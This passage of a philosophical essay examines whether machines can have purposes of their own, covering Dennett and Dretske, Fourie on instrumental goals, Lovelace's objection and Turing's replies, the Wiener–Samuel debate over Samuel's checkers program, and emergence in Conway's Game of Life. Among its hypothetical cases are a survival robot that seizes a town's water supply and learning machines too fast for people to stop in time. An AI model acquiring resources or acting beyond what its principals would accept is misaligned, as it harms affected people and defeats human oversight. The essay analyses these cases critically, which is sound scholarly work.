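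Dennett concedes an obvious difference between the two cases. The woman is a conscious engineer who thinks ahead, whereas genes want nothing and "could not be more stupid", as he puts it, and natural selection has no foresight. A defender of original intentionality can therefore reply that nobody gave human beings their purposes, so the premise about givers does not apply to us, and that our purposes are original because there is nobody else for them to belong to.

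Dennett answers that natural selection can favour a feature for one reason rather than another, even though no mind considers the reasons. Hearts survived because they pump blood, not because they thump. Anyone who says that eyes are for seeing already accepts purposes of this sort, and Dennett traces our own purposes back to them. He seems right that hearts have functions. But a function that comes from natural selection is quite different from a purpose that belongs to someone else, and his parallel needs a purpose that belongs to someone else. I can betray my employer by working against their purpose, but I don't betray anyone by declining to have children.

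The reply works for people, then, but it is harder to use against machines. If a process with no foresight can produce creatures with purposes of their own, a machine might also acquire purposes that way, and it would no longer be obvious that somebody gave it every purpose it has. Fred Dretske, who was on Searle's side, more or less accepted this. He told Dennett that an artefact could in principle acquire original intentionality, though not at the moment of creation. Engineers assign functions to a robot's internal states when they build it. After it has learned from its surroundings, some of those states may have functions that nobody assigned.

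Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske's account requires a sharp line between the period in which the robot learns what its states mean and the period in which it can make mistakes, and he questioned whether such a line exists. This is a serious problem for Dretske, who wanted each state to have one definite meaning. It is less serious for the idea that learning can give a machine new purposes, since people also develop purposes without a sharp end to childhood learning. Still, Dretske described only a possibility. To show that a particular machine has purposes of its own, someone would have to find a purpose that nobody gave it.

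### Why imposed ends lead to unplanned means

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, accepts that people impose all of a machine's ends but still expects machines to do things that nobody planned. He starts from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. A natural thing contains the source of its own characteristic changes, so an acorn grows into an oak without help. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and if it falls apart, someone has to put it back together. Its end, which is for people to sleep on it, comes from outside. Fourie argues that the ends of AI systems likewise come from the people who design, train and deploy them.

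Fourie argues that such a system need not stay within what those people want. A horse cannot become a cow, because its form limits how it develops, but nothing inside an artefact similarly confines it to its maker's aims. People can put it to new uses, and it can depart from what its maker wanted while working exactly as its structure dictates, as the routing program did in the timber yard.

He explains the unplanned means with what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, which is what must be the case for some end to come about. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams. If designers reward an AI system for planning far ahead and then deploy it where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources, though nobody told it to. The sleeping woman wanted only to be alive in 2401. If the rivers dry up in 2250, her robot will need another source of water, and the nearest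 may belong to a town. Taking that water would be unintended behaviour if she would never have agreed to it, but the robot could do it without having any ends of its own.

Fourie adds that several people usually impose ends on the same system. Its trainers may reward one thing, the firm that deploys it may want another, and its users may want something else. Some behaviour will also come from coincidence, as in Aristotle's example of a man who goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money.

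The argument depends less on the missing inner principle than Fourie suggests. Crowbars also lack one but don't acquire resources, while squirrels have one and hoard nuts. Systems seem to adopt unplanned means when they are given an end that can be reached in many ways, plenty of time, and the ability to search for a route. Aristotle's distinction explains only why being an artefact doesn't prevent a system from taking routes its maker would reject. "Necessity" is also often too strong a word, since the robot could perhaps go north and look for rain.

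Crowbars have unplanned effects, such as splintering a door frame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the environmental philosopher Steven Vogel thinks every artefact has unplanned effects, because builders always rely on processes they did not design and do not fully understand. But the robot would take the town's water as a means of keeping its owner alive, whereas the splintered frame is not a means to anything.

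Because such means follow from the ends people impose, Fourie concludes that engineers cannot remove them like a bug and should try to manage them instead. He suggests limiting what a system can do and how far ahead it plans. A survival robot that planned only one season ahead would have less reason to seize a town's reservoir, but it would probably also be worse at keeping its owner alive until 2401.

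## Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

Fourie expects machines to find methods that nobody planned. A much older argument, which goes back to a remark the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published in 1843, holds that a machine can do only what people already know how to order it to do. Most people know the remark in a shortened form, that a computer can only do what we tell it to, which blurs the difference between obeying orders and being limited by what the person giving them knows.

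### The remark in its setting

In 1840 the inventor Charles Babbage lectured in Turin on his Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would take its instructions from punched cards. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French. Lovelace translated it and added long notes, working closely with Babbage. Her translation and notes appeared as *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* (Menabrea and Lovelace, 1843). Nobody ever built the engine at full scale.

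Lovelace makes the remark at the start of her last note, where she warns against "exaggerated ideas" of what the engine could do. She writes that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, the engine can follow mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate new truths, and its purpose is to help people use what they already know. She then sets out, operation by operation, how the engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many formulas.

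Lovelace nonetheless suggested in an earlier note that the engine might compose elaborate music, if somebody could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form it could work on. She also expected it to produce results that nobody had yet worked out, as long as people knew which operations it should perform. Astronomers had calculated some 295 coefficients describing irregularities in the Moon's motion, but the published values agreed exactly for only 101 of them. For fourteen, the astronomers disagreed on whether the number was positive or negative. Lovelace thought the engine would remove the most common source of such errors.

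Lovelace's remark can mean that a machine does only what people order it to do (the obedience reading) or that it does only what people already know how to order (the knowledge reading). Suppose a bank clerk follows his manager's written instructions to the letter and does nothing else. The manager can spot a forged signature at a glance but can't write down how she does it. The obedience reading implies only that whatever the clerk does with a signature will come from his instructions, but the knowledge reading implies that he will never learn to spot forgeries, because she can't write the instructions.

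The mathematician Alan Turing pointed out in a 1950 footnote that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only". Halpern, in *No Ghost in the Machine*, calls this suggestion shabby because Turing paraphrased her with an "only" elsewhere in the same paper. Halpern thinks she meant that a computer can do everything we know how to order it to do and nothing else. He is probably right, since she immediately goes on to deny that the engine can anticipate truths. But neither of Turing's main answers depends on the missing word.

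### Surprise and teaching

Turing took the quotation from a 1949 book by the physicist Douglas Hartree, who wrote that Lovelace's remark did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself", or in which one could set up a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. He called the question of whether this was possible in principle exciting, though the machines built or planned by then did not seem to have this property.

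In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) agrees with Hartree and adds that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal digital computer, meaning that with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can learn, then in a sense the Analytical Engine could have learned too, although Lovelace had no evidence that would have led her to think so.

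Turing then considers a variant of the objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replies that machines often surprise him, though he admits that this is largely because he calculates hastily. For example, he might assume that the voltage in one place is the same as in another, forget the assumption, and be astonished by the result of the experiment. He expects a critic to object that the surprise comes from a creative act in his own mind and does the machine no credit. He replies that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative act when the source is a person or a book. He attributes the view that machines cannot surprise us to a mistake that he thinks philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to, assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

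This answer refutes an inference that people draw from the obedience reading, that a machine which only obeys cannot produce anything its designer did not expect. It does not refute the reading itself, because a machine can follow all its orders and still surprise the person who gave them. Lovelace never drew that inference, and the engine would have been useless to the astronomers if they had already known the right coefficients.

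The second answer comes near the end of the paper. Turing estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, about sixty people would need fifty years to program a machine to pass for a human being in typed conversation, so he wanted a quicker method. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. The machine could be built so that a punishment signal made it less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward made it more likely to. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

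Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The teacher may still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent, as a dog's owner can without knowing any neuroscience. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer struggles to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that Turing cared about learning machines because they answer Lovelace's objection, not because they answer the separate objection from mathematical logic.

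Teaching does pose a problem for the knowledge reading. The bank manager could give her clerk a list of measurements to take from each signature, a starting weight for each measurement, and a rule for adjusting the weights whenever he misjudges a signature. After ten thousand cheques he might be very good at spotting forgeries. He would still be following written instructions, even though she still could not write down how to tell a forgery. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned to play better than Samuel did, was an early example.

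A defender of Lovelace can reply that the manager did know how to order the clerk to learn. Turing accepts part of this. He says that the rules that fully describe how a learning machine operates never change, and that learning alters only lesser rules, which have only "an ephemeral validity". The obedience reading is therefore consistent with his second answer too. But the reply supports the knowledge reading only if knowing how to order something includes knowing how to order a search for what one does not know, and a reading that broad no longer rules out much.

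The obedience reading also supports the extension view less than it seems to, because orders can differ from intentions, as they did for the van in the timber merchant's yard. Even Halpern, who firmly sides with Lovelace, says that robots will do exactly what we have told them to do, which is not necessarily what we want.

### Why a fixed rule does not make results foreseeable

A simple procedure halves a whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, repeating until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, this takes ten steps and never goes above 40. Starting from 28, it takes eighteen steps and never goes above 52. Starting from 27, it goes to 82, 41, 124, 62, 31, 94, 47, 142 and 71, then continues to rise and fall, peaking at 9,232 on step 77 and reaching 1 on step 111.

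Anyone who can do arithmetic could check this on paper, but it is hard to see how anyone could guess it from the rule. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so the next step is always a halving. Combining the two steps only reduces the total from 111 to 70. Lovelace considered roughly this sort of example. She wrote that people might invent laws for series "in an arbitrary manner" and set the engine to work on them, though she expected little from this beyond "philosophical amusement".

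For decades mathematicians tried and failed to prove that the rule eventually takes every starting number to 1. Testing numbers one at a time cannot prove it, because there are infinitely many. If some number never reached 1, a program applying the rule to it would run forever, and someone watching could not tell from the wait alone whether it was about to finish.

It would therefore be useful to have a program that could examine any other program and say in advance whether it would stop. This is the halting problem, and no such program can exist. Suppose there were one, the checker, which took the text of any program together with an input and always answered correctly whether that program would stop on that input. Somebody could then write a second program, Contrary, which works as follows:

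1. Contrary receives the text of some program.
2. It uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Contrary stops at once.

When Contrary is run on its own text, it loops forever if the checker answers that it will stop, and stops if the checker answers that it will run forever. The checker is wrong in both cases, so it is not always right. Turing had published a closely related proof in *On Computable Numbers* in 1937.

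The proof shows only that no single method of checking whether a program will stop works for all programs. A designer can often show that a particular program will stop, and a sensible routing program has a time limit. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer with no outside input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself, so in principle one could find out by waiting. In practice the wait could be far too long, because even a thousand binary digits of memory allow about 10³⁰¹ different states.

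Predicting a program's behaviour is even harder for people who can see only its output. Turing had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He had the program and could work out any output himself, but he defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for an untried number. Trying every sixteen-figure number at two seconds each would take more than 500 million years.

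Whether behaviour is unforeseeable therefore depends on who is trying to predict it. An observer could not foresee the replies, but the designer could calculate them. The designer can hardly predict the number sequence better than anyone else, since even someone who knows the rule has to work through the steps. In both cases the machine only followed its rule, and Lovelace could have accepted both examples without withdrawing any part of her objection.

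### Originating and surprising

Sylvie Delacroix, who works on law and ethics, argued in 2021 that Turing had replaced Lovelace's question about whether machines can originate anything with one about whether they can surprise us. Lovelace never mentioned surprise. A rainbow may surprise someone without having originated anything, and an original theorem may not surprise a friend who knows how brilliant its author is. Turing seems to have made the swap knowingly. In a 1951 BBC broadcast, he said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say the machine had originated something. Researchers have also used surprise as a test for emergence, where it is just as unclear whose surprise should count.

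Delacroix separates trivial surprises, which arise because we can store and process only so much data, from surprises that lead us to question how we understand ourselves or our surroundings. Turing's surprise at voltages he had misjudged is trivial in this sense. "Move 37" by AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go, was a surprise of the second kind. Experts had not anticipated the move's value, and it made them reconsider widely shared assumptions about strategy.

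Delacroix nevertheless denies that AlphaGo originated anything. The move was one of the very many that the rules of Go allow, and in her view the experts did the originating when they saw what it called into question. She thinks that originating something requires interpreting people's shared expectations and challenging them while remaining intelligible to those people. She therefore reverses Turing's question and asks whether we could surprise a computer in more than a trivial way.

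She is right that surprise and origination are different things, which weakens Turing's first answer. Her case against AlphaGo is less convincing. Human Go players also make only moves that the rules allow, and human novelties also need experts who can see their point. Likewise, each step in an AI proof of an open mathematical problem follows accepted rules of logic, as it does in a human proof. Her remaining requirement is that the maker be trying to interpret and challenge shared expectations. That may well be what originality means in art, but it is harder to believe that a mathematician who stumbles on a new theorem without any such ambition has originated nothing.

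Turing also described a kind of origination that does not depend on surprise. He suggested that most minds respond to an idea as a piano string responds to a hammer, and then fall silent. In a few, a single idea sets off a whole theory, as one neutron can set off a growing reaction in a large enough atomic pile. He asked whether a machine could be like that. This seems closer than surprise to what Lovelace denied machines could do, though Turing called such comparisons "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than arguments.

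### The Lovelace test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried to make origination testable. They dismissed Turing's first answer, arguing that computers do things we did not intend because we are not clever or careful enough or because the hardware occasionally fails, and that neither amounts to originating something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* replies that people originate something nearly every time they have a conversation, by producing new sentences that suit the occasion. If that is enough, today's chatbots do it constantly, but Bringsjord and his colleagues wanted a more demanding standard.

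Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, lists three conditions for passing their test. The machine must produce an output, it must do so through a repeatable process rather than a hardware fluke, and its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, must be unable to explain how it produced the output. The program that runs the number sequence fails because its designer can go through all 111 steps.

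An obvious objection is that the test's result depends on what the designer knows. Suppose two companies train identical models, but one has much better tools for inspecting its model. The same poem, produced in the same way, might pass the test at the company with worse tools and fail it at the other. It would be odd if a machine's originality depended on how well its designer could inspect it.

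"Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test" can answer part of this. It deliberately makes the designer's knowledge central, on the grounds that Turing's conversation test encourages trickery. People who build programs to pass Turing's test know that they have only tried to fool the judges, and designers can't be fooled by their own tricks. The clause about someone with the same knowledge and resources also means that a machine doesn't pass merely because its designer is lazy, forgetful or dead. But the clause holds the designer's knowledge fixed, so it doesn't resolve the case of the two companies.

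Riedl reports nearly the opposite complaint, that no machine could ever pass because anyone with the resources to build one could also explain its output, given enough time. For a learning system, they could work out what data it must have needed. Whether the test is too easy or impossible seems to depend on what counts as an explanation. If retracing the calculation is enough, the makers of a trained model can in principle explain any output, provided they have kept the weights, the inputs and any random choices. If they have to say in terms a person can follow why the model wrote this line and not another, Amodei's remarks suggest that they often can't. But then a model could also pass by producing gibberish that nobody understood, since an output can be hard to explain without being original.

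Training data also makes it hard in practice to show that a language model has produced something creative, beyond what its programmer intended. One speaker on the podcast Mind Matters (2025) pointed out that someone making this claim would have to search everything the model was trained on to make sure the idea was not already there.

Riedl's replacement test leaves the designer out. A human judge asks the machine for a particular kind of work and sets conditions for it. In Riedl's example, the judge wants a love story whose young hero is kidnapped by aliens, while his sweetheart and a cat that can speak rescue the world. A referee rejects conditions that would be unrealistic for an average person. The judge keeps adding conditions until the machine fails, and the machine's score is the average number of rounds it passes with different judges.

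This test is much easier to run, and it doesn't depend on anyone knowing how the machine works. But a machine that passes has done what somebody ordered it to do, so its success is compatible with the obedience reading. It does challenge the knowledge reading, because the judge may know how to ask for the story without knowing how to write one.

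## Wiener and Samuel on machines that learn

In 1960 Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued in the journal *Science* about programs that learn to play checkers (draughts) better than the people who write them. Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written the best-known of these programs. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, a loose version of Lovelace's remark. He argued that machines sometimes "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which can make them both effective and dangerous. Samuel replied four months later that a machine's apparent intentions are its programmer's, or follow from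 the programmer's by rules that the programmer wrote.

### How the checkers program learned

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel estimated that a complete search of the game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, too many for anyone to work through. His program instead looked a few moves ahead, scored each board position it reached, and worked backwards to choose its next move, on the assumption that it would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest.

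The score was a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + …

Each *f* compares the two sides on one feature of the board, such as control of the centre, and each *w* is that feature's weight. Samuel supplied 38 features. The program used 16 at a time and kept replacing the least useful with others from the remainder. A separate term counted the pieces on each side, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces.

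The program learned by comparing its look-ahead score for the current position, on each turn, with the score it had given the position on its previous turn. The newer score took in moves further into the game, so Samuel treated it as more reliable. If the newer score was higher, the program had scored the earlier position too low, presumably because it had given too little weight to the features in its favour or too much to the features against it. If the newer score was lower, the opposite was probably true.

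The program did not change its weights directly. For each feature it kept a figure between −1 and 1, which recorded how consistently that feature had pointed in the same direction as the error. After each comparison it updated the figure:

new figure = old figure + (*s* − old figure) / 16

Here *s* is 1 if the feature and the error pointed the same way and −1 if they did not. For features in long use, the divisor rose to as much as 256. The feature with the highest figure got a fixed maximum weight. Each other feature's weight was that maximum divided by 2ⁿ, where *n* is the highest figure divided by that feature's figure, rounded down.

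In an example with invented numbers, the program uses only centre control and mobility, both sides have the same pieces, and the maximum weight is 8. The figures are 0.52 for centre control and 0.28 for mobility. Their ratio is about 1.86, so *n* is 1 and the weights are 8 and 4. The program is ahead by 3 on centre control and behind by 2 on mobility, which gives a score of 8 × 3 − 4 × 2 = 16. One turn later, looking ahead gives a score of 30, so the program had underrated its position by 14.

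Centre control had pointed the right way, so its figure rises to 0.52 + (1 − 0.52)/16 = 0.55. Mobility had pointed the wrong way, so its figure falls to 0.28 + (−1 − 0.28)/16 = 0.20. The ratio is now 2.75, so *n* is 2, and the weight on mobility drops from 4 to 2. With the new weights, the earlier position would have scored 24 − 4 = 20, which is closer to 30.

For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After Alpha had lost about three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, in case the learning had got stuck.

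Samuel reported that a computer could learn to play checkers better than the author of its program in 8 or 10 hours of playing time. Good amateurs who played the program partway through its first 28 practice games called it "tricky but beatable". By the end of those games it seemed a better-than-average player, though it still could not win an endgame with two kings against one in a double corner.

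Samuel did not choose the weights that produced this play. He gave all the features equal weight at the start, and at least twenty different ones held the top weight during those 28 games. Two of them lost the top place and later regained it with their signs reversed, so the program now treated as drawbacks what it had once treated as advantages.

Samuel himself chose the program's goal. The program never altered the term for having more pieces than the opponent, which he called one of the instructions "defining its task". If he had reversed the term's sign, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would have improved at it with practice. The learning procedure favoured scores that agreed with later scores, and a program could achieve perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, since their number never changes. Samuel pointed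 out this problem in a footnote and explained that the compulsory piece count prevented it.

### Wiener's argument from time

Wiener wrote that checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He thought they showed originality both in their tactics and in the weights they settled on, even though people had supplied the list of features. His main argument goes roughly as follows:

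1. A learning machine works out part of its own policy, and people may not foresee what it will do.
2. People can eventually understand what it did, but perhaps only long after it has finished.
3. They can prevent harm only if they find out in time that they need to step in.
4. If the machine is too fast for that, they must give it the right purpose before they start it.

Samuel's timings for his program support the second premise. Finding the available moves, making one and scoring the result took about 12 milliseconds. The program usually had about thirty seconds per move, so it could examine roughly 2,500 positions each turn. Although each step in the calculation would be understandable, a person checking the positions by hand at a minute each would need more than forty hours to review a single move.

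For the third premise, Wiener compares people in charge of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. An off switch is similarly useless to someone who does not know when to press it.

Wiener's claim that the checkers program escaped its designer's control is less clearly true. Samuel could stop the program whenever he liked. It regularly printed out its leading features and their figures, and he could return it to an earlier state by hand if the learning went wrong. He lost to it at checkers, but a coach can lose to a pupil and still control the training. He could not follow its reasoning while it was choosing a move, but in checkers that did not matter much.

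To show how machines could do real harm, Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also thought military planners might put learning machines in charge of launching nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

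The bottle factory illustrates the fourth premise well but the others poorly. The factory need not have learned anything, and six months is enough time for its owner to inspect the warehouse. He goes bankrupt because he gave the factory the wrong goal and then failed to check on it. The war machine fits the whole argument better, since its strategy would come from learning and people might have only minutes to reject it.

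Wiener's second argument is that slaveholders wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to help them and also completely obedient, which he thought were incompatible wishes. A clever Greek slave must often have dominated his Roman master. As machines become more capable, Wiener says, the rule of machines that the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in the nineteenth century comes closer. But the Greek slave had his own interests before anyone bought him, and the checkers program gives no reason to think a machine would have its own interests. The argument from time doesn't need this assumption, and it is stronger without the comparison to slavery.

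### Samuel's argument against a machine will

Samuel called his reply a refutation. He granted that machines outdo their designers in some respects, as a car does by going faster than its designer can run. He denied that they can be original in Wiener's sense. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his case, which comes down to this:

1. A machine does nothing until somebody has instructed it how to proceed.
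2. Its apparent intentions are therefore the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from the programmer's by the programmer's rules.
3. Carrying out and elaborating somebody else's wishes is not the same as having a will.
4. So the machine has no will of its own.

Samuel thought this would remain true of programs that changed their own rules or designed other machines, because somebody would first have to tell them how to do it. He wrote that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

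The first premise is true of the checkers program, but it does not imply Samuel's stronger claim that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. His 1959 paper describes the correct weights as "unknown and unspecified" at the start. He put in a procedure for finding weights, and the program derived the weights from the games it played. Some of those games were against other people, and Samuel found that an opponent's bad moves often misled the program until he changed the procedure. If "put in" covers everything that follows from the rules and from the moves anyone played against the program, the claim is true, but it no longer implies that the programmer put in whatever comes out.

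Samuel's choice between magic and illusion leaves out the common philosophical position that people have real wills even if their brains work mechanically. On that view, a mechanism can have a will without magic, because human beings are examples. Samuel could still say that his own program had nothing like a will, and he would surely be right. But he would have to argue for this from what the program does and how it works, because being a machine would not be enough to rule out a will.

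Samuel answered Wiener's argument from time with the example of a thermostat. Wiener had insisted that people make sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, and Samuel said nobody would deny this. Someone who wants the house at 70°F in the morning should set the thermostat to 70 and not to 32, but can then go to sleep without worrying that the furnace will come to prefer 32.

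This is a good answer to the fear that machines will change their goals, but a poor one to the rest of Wiener's argument. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, whereas a learning machine with the same goal might find a new way to keep the house warm, such as jamming the front door shut. The owner might object to that as much as to the wrong temperature.

Samuel's 1960 argument covered programs like his own, in which a person had organised the learning in detail. He made an exception for neural nets. Other researchers were experimenting with these networks of simple switching units, which start with random connections and change in response to reward and punishment. Samuel conceded that nobody would know the internal connections of such a machine, so its behaviour would be unpredictable and potentially dangerous. He was not worried, because the largest nets anyone could build were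 closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. If practical ones ever appeared, he wrote, people would have to examine their implications much more closely than he or Wiener had. Today's trained models are neural nets, so even by Samuel's own account, his reply does not settle the question for them.

### Subsidiary intentions

Wiener and Samuel hardly disagreed about the checkers program. Both knew that it played better than Samuel, who had supplied its features and learning procedure but not its weights. Both also thought that people must state a machine's purpose correctly. On most points both could be right, because Wiener was mostly concerned with the means a machine finds and with careless statements of its purpose, while Samuel was concerned with whether a machine could have ends of its own.

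The idea of a subsidiary intention connects the two concerns. After some practice, the program might give a lot of weight to controlling the centre. Samuel never had that aim, but he wanted the program to win and was happy for it to discover what helped. It seems fair to call the aim a subsidiary intention of Samuel's, much as the delivery firm's shorter route fitted what the dispatcher wanted.

In the bottle factory, the owner or his programmer specified maximum productivity, and making another unsaleable bottle follows from that by the rules of the program. By Samuel's definition, this too is a subsidiary intention derived from a human one, even though it is ruining the owner. Tracing an aim to a person's stated goal therefore doesn't show that the person would accept it.

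Samuel could have narrowed his definition of the programmer's subsidiary intentions to aims the programmer would accept, which would exclude the bottles. But then he could no longer say, without examining each machine, that its apparent intentions belong to its programmer. Somebody would first have to find out what those intentions were and whether the programmer approved of them. The broader definition gives Samuel a reason to deny that machines have ends of their own, but it leaves him with no answer to Wiener's warning about unintended behaviour.

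Wiener's examples don't support the idea of a machine with its own ends, since the factory and the war machine work toward exactly the goals that people gave them. Only the passage about slaves suggests anything more, and there Samuel's objection seems right. Samuel could have agreed with what Wiener said in a U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", because the word "machine" had stopped people from thinking about what machines can and cannot do.

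### Originality and obedience as selling points

Wiener attributed to the man in the street the belief that machines cannot be original. Samuel objected that scientists had held it since Babbage's day. In fact, researchers had been divided. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, in *Irreducible Worlds of Inexhaustible Meaning* (2023), describes machine learning in the early 1950s as, among other things, a way to handle unforeseen situations. Originality would appeal to someone with that aim, because a programmer can write rules only for situations she has thought of. A machine that will meet other situations has to come up with some of its responses itself.

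Samuel had a more practical version of the same motive. Programmers had to specify every method "in minute and exact detail", which was slow and expensive, and he hoped that programs that learned from experience would eliminate much of this work. The savings depended on the machine supplying details that no programmer had written. This does not contradict his reply to Wiener, but it means that he valued learning programs for the same feature that worried Wiener.

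Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, places Wiener's article in a period of widespread public fear of automation and accidental nuclear war. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. People did not know whether these machines would relieve them of drudgery or take their jobs.

IBM made many such machines and needed customers to feel comfortable with them. Two histories of the field, Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* and Daniel Crevier's *AI*, describe how talk of electronic brains frightened those customers. Around 1960, an internal report recommended that IBM end its broad support for AI research, and the company began to spread the message that computers can do only what people tell them to do. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper headline from that year in which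 IBM experts promise that electronic brains will not take over the world. In *Artificial Intelligence*, written while he was still at IBM, Samuel (1962) calls the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

IBM had also been glad to show that its computers could learn. Samuel demonstrated the checkers program on television in February 1956, and according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the company's president showed it to shareholders. Because IBM sold computers, it had reason to want people to be impressed by a program that could beat them at checkers and reassured by a statement that the machine had no will of its own.

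None of this counts against Samuel's argument, which should be judged on its premises. The company's interest also does not seem to explain why he believed it, because he held the same view long after he had left IBM. In 1981, writing from Stanford, he reviewed Wiener's 1952 essay *The Future of Automatic Machinery* for the mathematician P. R. Masani. Samuel (1981) found the essay level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". In a draft he was harsher about the essay, complaining that people who followed its point of view were blaming the computer for human failings.

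The 1952 essay was milder. Wiener wrote that if people kept control of their means of production, the age of the machine might be one of the greatest periods of human prosperity and culture. Machines were far less complex than brains, and the danger came from our own stupidity in material form, not from "an independent will". But he had not simply grown more fearful with age. In a 1949 draft for the *New York Times*, which Freethink describes, he had already warned that machines would do what we ask and not what we ought to ask. The bottle factory and the war machine of 1960 are also cases of human stupidity in material form, so they fit the 1952 essay, which Samuel praised.

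Samuel quoted Wiener's 1952 conclusion and declared it "still valid". But Wiener had based it partly on how simple computers were, and Samuel admitted that they had since become much more complex and would soon have a million circuit elements on a single chip. He could keep the conclusion only by relying on his own 1960 argument that a machine does nothing without instructions. He had also relied on the small size of neural nets when he applied the conclusion to them, and his 1981 comments do not mention neural nets.

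## Emergence and the tests for it

Some programs produce patterns that are not specified in their rules, and people who study these patterns call them emergent. Such patterns seem to conflict with Samuel's view that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody has put into it. According to Soler-Adillon's *The Open, the Closed and the Emergent*, George Henry Lewes coined the word "emergence" in 1875 while discussing effects that seem to be more than the sum of their causes, as water seems to be more than hydrogen and oxygen put together. Later writers have defined it in several incompatible ways, and some of their definitions exclude even the standard example.

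### Following a glider

The standard example comes from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all the cells change together, step by step, according to two rules:

- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours were alive at the previous step.
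- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours were alive, and otherwise dies.

Somebody chooses which cells are alive at the start, and the rules do the rest. The five-cell pattern known as a glider develops like this:

```
start     step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
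. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

Here (2,3) means the cell in row 2, column 3. At the start, (1,2) and (3,1) have only one living neighbour each, so they die. The other three living cells have two or three living neighbours and survive. The dead cells (2,1) and (4,2) each have exactly three living neighbours, so they come alive.

At step 2, (2,1) dies because it has one living neighbour and (3,2) dies because it has four, while (3,1) and (4,3) come alive. At step 3, (2,3) and (3,1) die with one living neighbour each, and (2,2) and (3,4) come alive. At step 4, (2,2) dies with one living neighbour and (3,3) dies with four, while (2,3) and (4,4) come alive. The original shape is back, one row lower and one column to the right.

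No cell has moved, since cells can only switch on and off, and none of the five original cells has stayed alive throughout. The two rules concern only how many live neighbours a cell has and contain nothing about gliders or movement.

### Weak and strong emergence

Bedau (1997) begins *Weak Emergence* by noting that emergent things seem to be made up of and generated by their parts, yet somehow autonomous from them. His definition is meant to show that a thing can have both features without any mystery.

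The definition applies to a system *S* made of parts. A macrostate *P* is a large-scale property that consists entirely of the states of the parts, such as the number of living cells. The microdynamic *D* is the rule by which the parts change, usually in response to nearby parts. The external conditions are everything else that affects the outcome. In a closed system without chance, they are only the starting state. In an open system they also include everything that enters from outside, and in a system with chance they include each chance event.

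*P* is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from *D* and the external conditions, but only by simulation. Simulating a system means applying *D* repeatedly, so the work grows in proportion to how far ahead one looks.

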